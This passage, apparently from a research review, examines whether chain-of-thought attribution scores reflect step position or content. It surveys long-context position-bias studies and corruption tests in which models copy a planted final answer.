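The bottom row is the baseline. The other two steps average 0.55 when placed last, so only 0.15 of the addition's 0.7 is specific to the addition. The addition also scores higher than either of the other steps when placed first. In this example, position accounts for most of the 0.7, but content matters too.

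The orders have to be balanced. *CRoS* (2026) is a training method that rewards chains whose answer becomes less likely when the steps are reordered. It keeps only shuffles that differ enough from the original order, as measured by Kendall's rank correlation. That correlation is the number of pairs of steps in their original order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs.

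Such a filter makes sense for training but would distort a baseline. With three steps and a threshold of zero, the remaining orders are 2, 3, 1; 3, 1, 2; and 3, 2, 1. Step 1 comes last in two of them and step 3 in none, so the average for the last position would mostly reflect step 1. Rotating the steps avoids this. Differences in step length also need to be accounted for, because summed token scores favour longer steps.

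Shuffling also leaves most of the content in the text. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled all the words across each chain and asked models for the answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 89.67% accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, compared with 0% without a chain. A single shuffled chain is therefore not a content-free control. The average over balanced orders still works as a baseline, because the informative words appear in every position equally often.

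A step that contains the answer needs separate treatment. In *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), shuffling the steps of arithmetic chains reduced accuracy, but keeping the answer step at the end while shuffling the rest recovered 99% of the loss in a Qwen model and 93% in a Llama model. A baseline that averages over all orders would mix runs that end with the answer step and runs that don't. Two possible solutions are to delete the answer step before rotating the others, or to keep it in place and calculate a baseline only for the remaining steps.

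Researchers could replace the steps with unrelated sentences of matched length, as Kamp and colleagues replaced words with punctuation. This removes the content, but the model may process such strange text differently. Rotation keeps the content but breaks the logical order, so the addition may come before the multiplication it relies on. If both baselines rise by a similar amount, the rise is less likely to come from either kind of disruption.

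If the baseline is flat but attribution in the real chain is concentrated in the late steps, the cause must be the content of the steps or their order. If the baseline rises, position is at least part of the cause, but the baseline can't show whether the method or the model is responsible. The hint test in *Reasoning or Retrieval?* can help distinguish the two. Its hints changed R1-Llama-8B's answer at a rate of 0.602 when placed at the start of the chain and 0.665 at the end, which suggests a mild recency bias at most. If a baseline for that model rose steeply on the same chains, the attribution method would be the more likely cause.

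### Baselines on reasoning chains

No published study appears to include a position-only baseline for step-by-step attribution scores on reasoning chains, though a few studies from 2026 have used related controls.

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared attention to original chains with attention to the same chains with their sentences shuffled, using 50 examples per task. On grade-school maths, their attention measure was 26% for original chains and 19% for shuffled ones in Qwen3-8B, but 23% for both in the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. They classified gaps of at least 7 percentage points as attention to meaning and smaller gaps as attention to position. The measure covers the chain as a whole, so it can't show whether late steps get more attention than early ones.

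The classification is also doubtful. A model that attends to the number 11 wherever it appears is responding to content, but shuffling the sentences would not change its attention. Basu and Chakraborty report that removing single sentences changed the small model's answer 55% of the time on these problems. They suggest that the model uses its chain without reading the content. A simpler explanation is that it uses the content of the sentences but is largely insensitive to their order.

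*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed the steps with the highest attribution scores and compared the effect with that of suppressing other steps at matched positions. If the scores predicted influence beyond what position predicts, suppressing the high-scoring steps should usually have had the larger effect. But the 70 non-zero results split almost evenly, with 33 positive and 37 negative. This is only weak evidence against the scores because non-zero results were sparse.

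A related control comes from research on AI agents, where monitors try to identify the step at which a run went wrong. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was right 67–96% of the time, mostly because of how the failures were labeled. When an agent gave up, the convention was to label the point where it did so, which was usually near the end. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

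They recommend reporting a method's gain over the best rule that ignores content:

gain = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best rule

Each candidate rule always picks the same position, either the first, middle or last step. The best rule is chosen on half of the runs and its accuracy is measured on the other half, to avoid favouring a rule that fits the data by chance.

Measuring this gain requires known correct answers, which reasoning chains rarely have, but the rules are easy to compare with attribution scores. For example, a rule that always names the last step would match ContextCite's top choice in 81% of the Chinese chains from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

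## Long-context tests of primacy and recency

Behavioural tests can help show whether a rising baseline comes from the model itself. Researchers put the same information in different places in a long prompt and count how often the model answers correctly. Almost all of these tests use outside text, not the model's own reasoning, so they provide only indirect evidence about chains of thought.

### The U-shaped curve

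In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of this kind. They gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage contained the answer. The rest were those that a search system ranked as most relevant among passages without the answer. The question came after the passages, and only the position of the answer passage changed.

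Accuracy was usually highest when the answer passage came at the beginning or end, and lowest when it was in the middle. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the gap could exceed 20 percentage points. The model scored 88.3% when given only the answer passage and 56.1% when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages, its lowest scores fell below 56.1%.

A second test removed nearly all meaning from the text. The prompt listed 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model was given one identifier and had to return its partner. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect at every length, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct again did worst when the pair was in the middle. MPT-30B-Instruct uses ALiBi, the encoding that penalises distance, so such a penalty evidently doesn't guarantee that accuracy rises steadily towards the end.

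Repeating the request before the list as well as after it made retrieval of the identifiers nearly perfect, but hardly changed how accuracy varied with position for Wikipedia passages. A chain of thought also comes after the question, so the question is already in context when the model reads its own steps. The result for passages suggests that putting the question first doesn't remove position effects in ordinary text.

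### How full the context window is

Later studies disagreed about whether the dip in the middle exists. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) traced much of the disagreement to input length relative to the model's context window (the most text it can take in). They tested six open-weight models with 24 to 70 billion parameters and windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, filling between 6% and 100% of each window.

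Each input hid a short story at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text. In one story, Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. A retrieval question asks for something the story states outright, such as whether Julie is younger than Julian. The matching reasoning question, whether Samantha is younger than Julian, requires combining both facts. The two biases are simple differences:

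primacy bias = accuracy at the beginning − accuracy in the middle

recency bias = accuracy at the end − accuracy in the middle

The U shape was strongest when the input took up no more than half of the context window. In longer inputs, the primacy bias faded while the recency bias remained, until accuracy was highest for information at the end, lower for the middle and lowest for the beginning.

Most chains are far too short to reach the range where accuracy rose steadily towards the end of the input. A chain of 2,000 tokens fills less than 2% of a 128,000-token window, below the smallest share tested. It fills a quarter of an 8,000-token window, and at that share the models' accuracy followed a U-shaped curve.

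The half-window threshold does not always hold, and the curve also depends on the task. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) found a dip in the middle of user histories of more than 400,000 tokens. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found none when Claude looked up precisely labelled facts about drugs, even with 97.5% of its window full. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, accuracy on some tasks was lowest in the middle. But most models were best at filling in a missing sentence when it belonged in the middle of the document.

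Veseli and colleagues also tested whether position affects reasoning itself or only retrieving the facts. When a model answered the retrieval question correctly, it got the matching reasoning question right 72–82% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 35–52% when it failed at retrieval. Reasoning accuracy also varied much less with position when retrieval succeeded. In those cases, position made almost no difference for Mistral-Small-24B and one Llama model (Llama-3.3-70B in the text, Llama-3.1-70B in a figure caption). They conclude that reasoning inherits most of its position effects from retrieval.

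This doesn't fully separate retrieval from reasoning. The questions had two possible answers, so a model that never found the story could still get about half of the retrieval questions right by guessing. Some failed searches therefore count as successes, and the remaining position effect may be smaller than it appears. It could also be larger if only the easiest stories pass the retrieval test in the middle position, because high reasoning accuracy on those stories would make the curve look flatter than it is. Veseli and colleagues consider this unlikely because the stories within each dataset are equally complex.

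If position mainly affects the search for information, it should matter little in a chain like Roger's, which has three short steps, but it could matter more in a chain with hundreds.

### Moving the question instead of the evidence

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, audited 11 long-context benchmarks and found that none controlled all three of the reasoning task's position, the surrounding text and the total length. Their own test, Context Rot Evaluation, does. It places a grade-school maths problem in the middle or at the end of about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of filler. The filler is other maths problems with worked solutions, other problems without solutions, or unrelated prose.

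The table gives accuracy with worked solutions as filler. Each figure comes from 50 problems.

| Model | End, 8K | Middle, 8K | End, 64K | Middle, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90% | 4% | 94% | 0% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 84% | 96% | 8% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 98% | 90% | 100% | 68% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 92% | 80% | 90% | 56% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | 94% | 94% | 98% | 98% |
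| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 94% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 96% | 98% | 94% | 96% |

Position barely affected five of the nine models, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed almost completely in the middle. With only 50 problems per cell, the smaller differences could easily be noise. Of the 27 gaps, including those at 32,000 tokens, six were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

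The filler mattered as much as the position. With unsolved problems as filler, even the four newest models lost 16 to 56 percentage points when the target problem moved to the middle. With unrelated prose at 8,000 tokens, none of the five models tested changed by more than 4 points, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost about 30 points when the prose was longer.

In many of these failures, the models seem to have been confused about which problem to solve. Among the five older models, 76% of wrong answers matched a filler problem's answer when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Adding a second copy of the target problem at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their normal accuracy at 8,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from other questions may describe their results better than a general sensitivity to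 position.

The test also has no condition with the problem at the beginning, so it can't distinguish a recency bias from a U-shaped curve. In a chain of thought, the question doesn't move, so the closest parallel is that a chain often contains several numbers that could be the answer. If a model chooses the latest candidate when it is unsure, its late steps would gain influence mainly in chains with competing results. Nobody has tested this with the Context Rot design, but the small effects in unrelated prose fit the idea that position matters most when the text contains something the model could confuse with what it needs.

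### Newer models and thinking before answering

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-document test with eight newer models, from Qwen3-1.7B to the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4. They tried the answer document in five positions and measured the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy. In English, the gap was 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 to 3.5 for the others. Most accuracy curves were still U-shaped. Averaged over English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, the gap was 8.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.2 for GPT-5.2.

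These gaps are much smaller than the 20 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the new test was probably easier because Li and colleagues drew their irrelevant passages at random, whereas Liu and colleagues chose ones that resembled the answer passage. The smallest gaps may also be mostly noise. A difference of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500, and chance alone will produce some gap between the highest and lowest of five accuracies.

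The curves for DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro became even flatter when the models wrote long reasoning before answering. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better in this thinking mode. In about two thirds of them, they credited the improvement to the model comparing conflicting documents or identifying the relevant one.

A flat curve over documents is compatible with a strong recency bias over the chain. A thinking model can copy a fact from any document into its reasoning, which puts the fact close to the answer. A model that relied heavily on recent text would benefit the most from doing this. Once the chain is finished, the model produces its final answer without further thinking, so results for direct answers may be the better guide to how it reads its own chain.

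*Counting on Thinking* (2026) used a counting task in which every occurrence of a target should have equal weight, and found that direct answers gave more weight to recent occurrences. Thinking changed this weighting because the model counted in writing. A written count puts the running total in the latest step, which can itself shift attribution towards later steps.

Reasoning can also make earlier text harder to use. In *RecaLLM* (2026), models solved a maths problem and then looked up a value in a dictionary in the prompt. They were worse at the lookup after reasoning than when they did it directly. When a model had solved the problem, the researchers inserted the right key and the exact beginning of the dictionary entry into its text. Accuracy recovered only partly, and less in longer prompts. Greater distance from the dictionary is one possible cause, but the reasoning in between could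 also interfere in other ways.

### The position of answer options

Multiple-choice tests instead measure whether a model prefers an option because of its place in the list. Li and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, by placing the correct answer always at A, then always at B, C or D. For Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy differed by 15.3 percentage points between the best and worst placements when the model answered directly, and by 56.9 points when the prompt included five example questions with answers. Accuracy was generally highest when the correct answer came first, whereas the curve for documents is U-shaped.

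Asking for step-by-step reasoning without giving examples reduced the gap in six of the eight models. The gap fell to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 12.1 to 2.7 for the much larger Qwen3-235B. It stayed at 3.6 for GPT-5.2 and rose slightly for DeepSeek-V3.2.

*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) found that option bias grew with the length of the reasoning in 12 of the 13 configurations it tested, with correlations of 0.11 to 0.41. This result and the finding that reasoning reduces bias can both be true, because one compares longer and shorter chains and the other compares answers with and without reasoning. For example, a model might have a gap of 12 points when it answers directly, 2 points after a short chain and 5 after a long one. The correlations are also modest, since even at 0.41, length accounts for only about 17% of the variation in a linear fit.

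Reasoning may help less when there is no correct answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured economic preferences in four models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Asking the models to reason increased the estimated position bias in three and reversed its direction in Qwen3-8B.

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models used as judges favoured the last option, more so on questions of preference than of fact. It suggests that models learn to treat later text as more conclusive because they are trained on text that moves from reasoning to a conclusion. If so, the same tendency could increase the influence of late steps in a chain of thought.

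Option bias is weak evidence of whether a model relies on late steps, because the options appear in the prompt, before any reasoning. A model that chooses A more often after a long chain is favouring a position in the list, and its late steps may have had no unusual influence on that choice.

### From documents to reasoning steps

Documents in a retrieval test are independent, so researchers can reorder them without changing what any of them means. But steps in a chain of thought build on one another, so even a model with no positional preference may rely mostly on the last one. A flat curve over documents therefore doesn't imply that reliance on steps should be flat.

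Position can also influence what the model writes in the chain. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) reports that moving information in the prompt mainly changes which words the model outputs in retrieval tasks, but changes the course of the chain in reasoning tasks. Scores for a finished chain can't capture that change of course. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) tests the influence of a model's own first steps, noting that earlier position studies mostly tested text the model hadn't written.

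*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) comes closer to testing a chain of thought, where several pieces of evidence feed into a judgement. It put the same item in the first, fourth, seventh or tenth of ten slots, filled the others with neutral text and recorded the model's stated belief. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the first slot had an advantage of 0.69 decibels over the average of the other three. If the scale is the usual one for odds, that is a difference of about 17% in the odds. Reasoning reduced the advantage by 0.49 decibels. In another model, trained by reinforcement learning, a similar shift turned a slight preference for the first slot into a slight preference for later ones.

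When sources contradict each other, even the direction of the bias varies. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), seven models with 8 to 120 billion parameters all favoured the first piece of evidence. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models generally did better when the source they should follow came later in the prompt, though Gemma models were accurate in either order. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model will favour the later of two conflicting steps.

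The hint test in *Reasoning or Retrieval?* remains the most direct evidence because it places the hints inside the chain of thought. Hints at the end had only a small advantage, but the test used only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure of recency bias. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 99% when a key fact is in the first step and 99.9% when it is in the last. The odds differ by a factor of ten, but a model that always outputs its most probable answer is right both times. Accuracy would not change, while scores on a log-odds scale, such as ContextCite's, would rise by 2.3. A small position effect on accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a recency bias large enough to shape an attribution profile.

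The smallest model in the study by Li and colleagues had the largest position effects, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the largest in the Context Rot tests. Ferrao and colleagues found their steep slopes in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is smaller than either, so a real recency bias is a more plausible explanation for that model's scores than for a much larger model's.

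## Corruption tests and the place of the written answer

In a corruption test, researchers replace part of a chain of thought with wrong text, give the chain back to the model and measure how much the model's accuracy or confidence drops. Unlike most long-context tests, corruption tests use actual reasoning chains, and they don't depend on attribution scores. But most of the chains state the answer, usually at the end, so a model may simply copy it.

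Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut chains short, reworded them, added mistakes to them or replaced them with rows of dots, then checked whether the final answer changed. In one of their examples, the model has to calculate 5!, and its chain ends with "1x2x3x4x5 = 120" and "So the final answer is 120." In the version with a mistake, both lines give 100 instead, and the model answers 100. The model evidently used the chain, but it could have either followed the multiplication or copied the answer from the last line.

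Lanham and colleagues report that reliance on the chain varied greatly between tasks, and that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of them. Reliance was highest on AQuA and LogiQA, two multiple-choice benchmarks, perhaps because the models performed poorly on them without a chain. Researchers still use modified versions of the tests. For example, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain with a single "..." because repeated dots give less reliable measurements.

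Later studies often damage one part of the chain at a time and treat the part whose damage causes the largest loss as the place where the computation happens. Garcia argues that when chains end with an answer line, this procedure mostly finds the answer line.

### With and without the answer line

Garcia took reference solutions from GSM8K, each with at least four steps and a closing line such as "The answer is 24", and divided each solution into thirds. A program altered one third at a time by swapping arithmetic operators, raising numbers by one and exchanging words such as "plus" and "minus". The model then read the question and the altered chain and gave its answer. Because the other two thirds stayed as written, the test measures each third's direct effect on the answer.

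| Chains | Model | Intact | First third wrong | Middle third wrong | Last third wrong | No chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, with answer line | Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 98% | 97% | 21% | 6% |
| GSM8K, line removed | Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 94% | 90% | 92% | 6% |
| Synthetic, no answer line | Phi-3-mini | 80% | 3% | 72% | 70% | 23% |
| MATH, with boxed answer | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69% | 72% | 66% | 6% | 1% |
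| MATH, answer removed | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54% | 56% | 39% | 51% | 1% |

Corrupting the last third of the chain lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points with the answer line in place, but by only 4 points without it. Without the line, corrupting the middle third had a slightly larger effect. The results on competition maths were similar. The column for accuracy without a chain is a necessary control, because a model that can answer from the question alone would stay accurate however the chain was corrupted. This control is also the first part of the protocol that Garcia recommends.

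Garcia designed the 60 synthetic problems so that the first steps name the quantities, later steps calculate with them, and the last third doesn't restate the answer. On these problems, Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, lost 77 points when the first third was wrong and 10 points, which is within the range of chance, when the last third was wrong. A model that only gave more weight to recent text should also have lost the most points on these problems when the last third was wrong.

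The synthetic problems differ from GSM8K in other ways, so Garcia also added an answer line to them. A correct line raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 17% to 57%. A wrong line reduced accuracy to zero, and the model gave the planted answer 62% of the time.

Removing the answer line has side effects. Garcia replaced it with a placeholder sentence, and one version ("Therefore. Let me verify this computation.") led Qwen2.5-7B to put a minus sign in front of its answer in 94 of 100 cases. A more neutral sentence helped, but accuracy on intact chains was still only 27%, compared with 61% when the answer line was present. Corrupting the last third of the chain then raised accuracy by 12 points.

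Because of this low baseline, Garcia relies on the 76 of 300 problems that the 7B model solved both with and without the line. On those problems, the loss from a wrong last third shrank from 97 points to 11. But the model didn't need the line to solve them, so the result may not apply to the rest. Formatting errors could also explain much of the baseline drop. In a related run without the answer line, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 32% to 99% when Garcia ignored stray minus signs.

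Qwen3-8B doesn't fit the explanation well. With the answer line present, it lost no points whichever third was wrong, and without the line it lost about 3 points when the last third was wrong. Garcia counts this as support, but under the explanation the loss should have been larger with the line. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the 76-point drop comes from 100 problems or 300. Garcia is its only author, though the code and data are public.

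### Right reasoning with a wrong answer

Garcia's second experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. It used 300 problems per condition for Qwen2.5-3B and 150 for Qwen3-8B.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 100% | 100% |
| wrong | right | 95% | 99% |
| right | wrong | 40% | 35% |
| wrong | wrong | 2% | 5% |

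A correct answer line almost completely made up for wrong reasoning, but the models often still answered wrongly when only the reasoning was correct. Garcia's estimate of only 1 to 5 points for the effect of reasoning applies when the answer line is correct and accuracy has little room to rise. When the line was wrong, correct reasoning raised accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger one, though the answer line still had the larger effect in both.

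The third condition, correct reasoning with a planted wrong answer, is the most useful for comparing models. Garcia tested several model families on two versions of it, the second with a more strongly worded wrong answer. The table shows how often each model gave the planted answer.

| Model | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | – | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | – | 98% |
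| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 98% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6% | 17.5% |
| Phi-4-14B | 30% | – |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1% | – |

Among the larger models, those with more parameters followed the wrong line less often. The often-quoted fall from 100% at 7B to 1% at 32B mixes the two versions, taking the 7B figure from the second and the 32B figure from the first. On the first version alone, the rate for the Qwen2.5 models fell from 59% to 6% to 1% as size increased. The 100% figure also counts answers with the wrong sign, such as −260 for a planted 260. Under strict matching it was 30%, though the model never gave the correct answer under either rule.

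Model family also matters, since the three 14B models ranged from 6% to 48%. Garcia tested only one larger model, on 100 problems. On the 70 problems it couldn't answer from the question alone, it followed the wrong line once and was right 93% of the time, so its resistance doesn't seem to come from solving the problems without the chain.

Larger models may be better at detecting and repairing errors in a chain. GPT-4 often did so in the study by Paul and colleagues. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models, especially larger ones, often give the right answer even when they receive only a corrupted chain, without the question. A small loss of accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a large model did not use the damaged step.

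Further tests make some simpler explanations unlikely. Qwen2.5-3B followed a wrong line 69% of the time when the reasoning before it was the model's own, so unfamiliar text isn't the cause. Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, doesn't create the tendency either, because on the first version of the test Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong line 90% of the time without this training and 59% with it. The tendency also isn't limited to numbers, since Qwen2.5-3B followed the wrong line 76% of the time on 150 commonsense questions with answers in words.

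Garcia stopped Qwen2.5-3B after each step of its own chain and asked for the answer immediately, to test whether the model had calculated the answer before it could copy it. Accuracy was 2% after the first step, 14% after the second and 27% after the third, compared with 56% with the complete chain. The model evidently needed the steps to produce the answer.

### Copying the last number

*The Readout Shortcut* examines this copying in three smaller models: Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. Its author, Ming Liu, gave each model a written GSM8K solution followed by "####", which marks the answer in that dataset, and let the model fill in the number. The main experiments used problems the model had solved correctly on its own.

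In the first comparison, Ming Liu changed the numbers in the chain but left every occurrence of the correct answer intact. Qwen was right 100% of the time and Llama 99%, both within half a point of their accuracy with clean chains. When the correct answer was changed too, accuracy fell to 8% for Qwen and 12% for Llama. The intermediate numbers had almost no effect on accuracy as long as the models could copy the answer from the chain.

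This doesn't show whether the models could use the intermediate steps. To find out, Ming Liu kept those steps correct and varied only what came at the end.

| End of the chain | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chain at all | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| Right steps, wrong final number | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Right steps, cut off before the answer | 40% | 18% | 6% |
| Cut off, plus a closing sentence without a number | 46% | 20% | 21% |

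The models did worse with a wrong final number than with none. Qwen copied the wrong number 92% of the time, Llama 91% and Gemma 57%. When the chain stopped before the answer, Qwen could finish the calculation in 40% of cases. In Roger's chain, this would mean that the model could complete "5 + 6" by itself but would answer 12 if the chain contained "5 + 6 = 12". Most of the answers the models recovered were simple to calculate. In about three quarters of the problems, one operation on the numbers in the last remaining sentence was enough.

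The paper treats free generation as further evidence of copying. When the models wrote their own chains, their answer matched the last number in the chain 96–97% of the time overall and 91–96% of the time when the answer was wrong. But a model that made a mistake in its final calculation and then accurately reported the result would also produce this match. The experiments that change the number are much stronger evidence.

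Disabling parts of the models gives some idea of the mechanism. Ming Liu identified the five attention heads (units that run attention in parallel) in Llama that attended most to the correct answer. Disabling them reduced accuracy from 99% to 79%, while disabling random sets of five had no effect. None of the 21 failures copied a number exactly, and 14 were two or three times the correct answer. Disabling the top five heads in Qwen did not reduce its accuracy, and it took 17 to halve it, so the copying seems to be more spread out in that model.

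Scale also affects how often models copy a wrong answer. When a sentence with a wrong answer followed a correct chain, the small Qwen and Llama models copied the wrong number 87–95% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B did so 9.5% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 5–32%, depending on how the wrong number was chosen. These larger models were more selective about which number they copied, but they still depended heavily on the correct answer being somewhere in the chain. Its presence made a difference of 94 points for Qwen and 80 for Llama. Size isn't the only factor, since Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, copied the wrong number in only 12–19% of the cases where it could be tested properly.

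The 9.5% for Qwen2.5-7B is hard to reconcile with Garcia's 59% and 100% for the same model. Garcia replaced the correct answer line, whereas Ming Liu left the correct answer step in the chain and added a wrong sentence after it. The prompts and answer markers also differed. Whatever the reason, a model doesn't follow wrong answers at a fixed rate, so neither paper's figure should be assumed to hold for a different chain format.

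Results for smaller models are also hard to reconcile. After Garcia removed the answer line, the last calculation in most chains still contained the result, yet corrupting that calculation lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score by only 4 points. In Ming Liu's experiments, a wrong result in a similar place severely hurt Qwen2.5-1.5B's performance. The larger model may be better at checking calculations, or Garcia's placeholder sentence may have separated the wrong number from the answer.

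If the copying explanation is right, models should depend more on the order of the steps when there is no number to copy. Ming Liu shuffled the steps in two logic tasks with three answer options each, where guessing gives 33%. On logical deduction, Qwen's accuracy fell from 90% to 40% and Llama's from 43% to 9%. On tracking objects that change places, Qwen's fell from 89% to 59% and Llama's from 72% to 36%. Shuffled GSM8K chains kept 68–87% of their benefit. The prediction held, but logic tasks differ from arithmetic in many ways, and in the tracking task the order of events is part of the question.

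### Measuring lost confidence

Ye and colleagues measured lost confidence with Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD). It works with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and starts from the margin between the correct answer and its strongest rival:

LD = (highest logit of a correct token − highest logit of any other token) / S

NLDD = 100 × (LD with the clean chain − LD with the corrupted chain) / |LD with the clean chain|

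If the margin falls from 8 to 2, NLDD is 75. At 100, the correct answer and its rival are tied, and above 100, the rival is ahead. A negative value means that the corruption made the model more confident in the correct answer.

S is the average spread of the model's logits on clean chains, and is meant to make models with different logit scales comparable. But S is the same in both LD terms, so it cancels out of NLDD, and any comparability comes from dividing by the clean margin. When the clean margin is small, this division can produce a huge score. For example, if the margin falls from 0.1 to −1.9, NLDD is 2,000. Ye and colleagues exclude only margins below one millionth, which may partly explain why the score of 97 for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K has a confidence interval of 69 to 122.

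They report a peak 70–85% of the way through the chain, at the step with the highest average NLDD, excluding the first step. They call this peak the reasoning horizon, the point after which steps stop mattering. Every set of scores has a highest value, so the calculation would return a horizon even if all steps mattered equally. As a check, they also looked for the steepest fall in NLDD, which was always within one step of the peak.

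These tests delete everything after the corrupted step, so distance from the answer can't explain why some steps score higher than others. But the deletion also removes the result if it appears later in the chain. Suppose we change step 2 of Roger's chain to "2 cans of 3 balls make 7" and cut off step 3. The model loses both the correct 6 and the 11 it could have copied. Comparing this with a chain that stops after the correct step 2 would show how much of the loss comes from the error.

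For GSM8K, NLDD uses only the first token of the answer. One corruption changes 30 to 32. In a model that splits numbers into digits, the right and wrong answers would start with the same token, so NLDD could miss an error that the model had copied in full.

The most surprising result is for Gemma-2-9B on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems about invented creatures. The model answered 99% of the problems correctly with clean chains but had an average NLDD of −52, so damaging and shortening the chain raised its confidence in the correct answer. After step 11 of 16, the score fell from −23 to −120. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model had already reached its answer and that the written steps only interfered.

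The form of the corruption could also contribute. It changes statements such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the answers are true or false. A negative statement might make the model more likely to answer "False", which is correct for some questions. The other two models had positive scores on the same task, 84 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 21 for Llama (the paper's text swaps these figures), so any such effect didn't dominate in those models.

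### Is it the position or the answer?

Wrong text at the end of a chain of thought may do the most damage either because it comes last or because it states an answer. To separate these explanations, researchers can change the text at a given position or move the same text elsewhere in the chain.

Removing the answer line does the first of these. So does an experiment in *The Readout Shortcut* that put the same wrong number, in four different wordings, at the end of a correct chain. The table shows how often the models copied the wrong number.

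| Wording | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| "Therefore, the answer is X" | 89% | 88% |
| "But wait, actually it should be X" | 77% | 85% |
| the number alone | 45% | 26% |
| "Note: X" | 21% | 34% |

The number came last every time, yet the rate of copying varied by a factor of more than two in both models. A number therefore has to look like an answer, as well as come last, to have its full effect. Even so, 21–45% is a high rate of copying for a number with no stated connection to the question.

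The opposite test moves the answer. Garcia gave Qwen2.5-7B correct reasoning with a wrong answer, placed either as the last step or in a "Context:" header before the question. The model followed the wrong answer 59% of the time when it was the last step and 2% of the time when it was in the header. If only the presence of a stated answer mattered, the rates would have been similar. But the header was outside the chain, and a model might reasonably treat background information differently from a conclusion.

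Another of Garcia's tests kept the wrong answer inside the chain. The model gave that answer in 5% of cases when it was at the beginning, 1% in the middle and 39% at the end. This is weaker evidence for an effect of position than it appears, because accuracy was also lower in the early positions when the chain contained the correct answer. It was 15% at the beginning and 53% in the middle, compared with 94% at the end. The rearranged chains seem to have disrupted the model's output regardless of which answer they contained.

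Garcia then replaced the wrong line at the end with "The computation above confirms the reasoning." The model never gave the wrong answer in 100 trials, which Garcia takes as proof that content matters and position doesn't. However, the wrong answer was no longer in the text, so the model had nothing to follow. The test does show that the model didn't produce those wrong answers by itself.

Ming Liu moved the whole step containing the correct answer and shuffled the other steps around it. Qwen's accuracy rose slowly from 61% with the answer step at the front to 69% three quarters of the way through, then jumped to 99% at the end. Llama's accuracy at the same three positions was 67%, 77% and 96%. A smooth preference for recent text would not produce such a jump.

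The jump could still come from competition between numbers. When the answer step isn't last, another step is, and the model may copy that step's result instead. But both models found the correct answer more than 60% of the time even when it was in the first step. That is too often for a model that always copies the last number, and it fits the finding that models are less likely to copy ordinary numbers than ones presented as answers.

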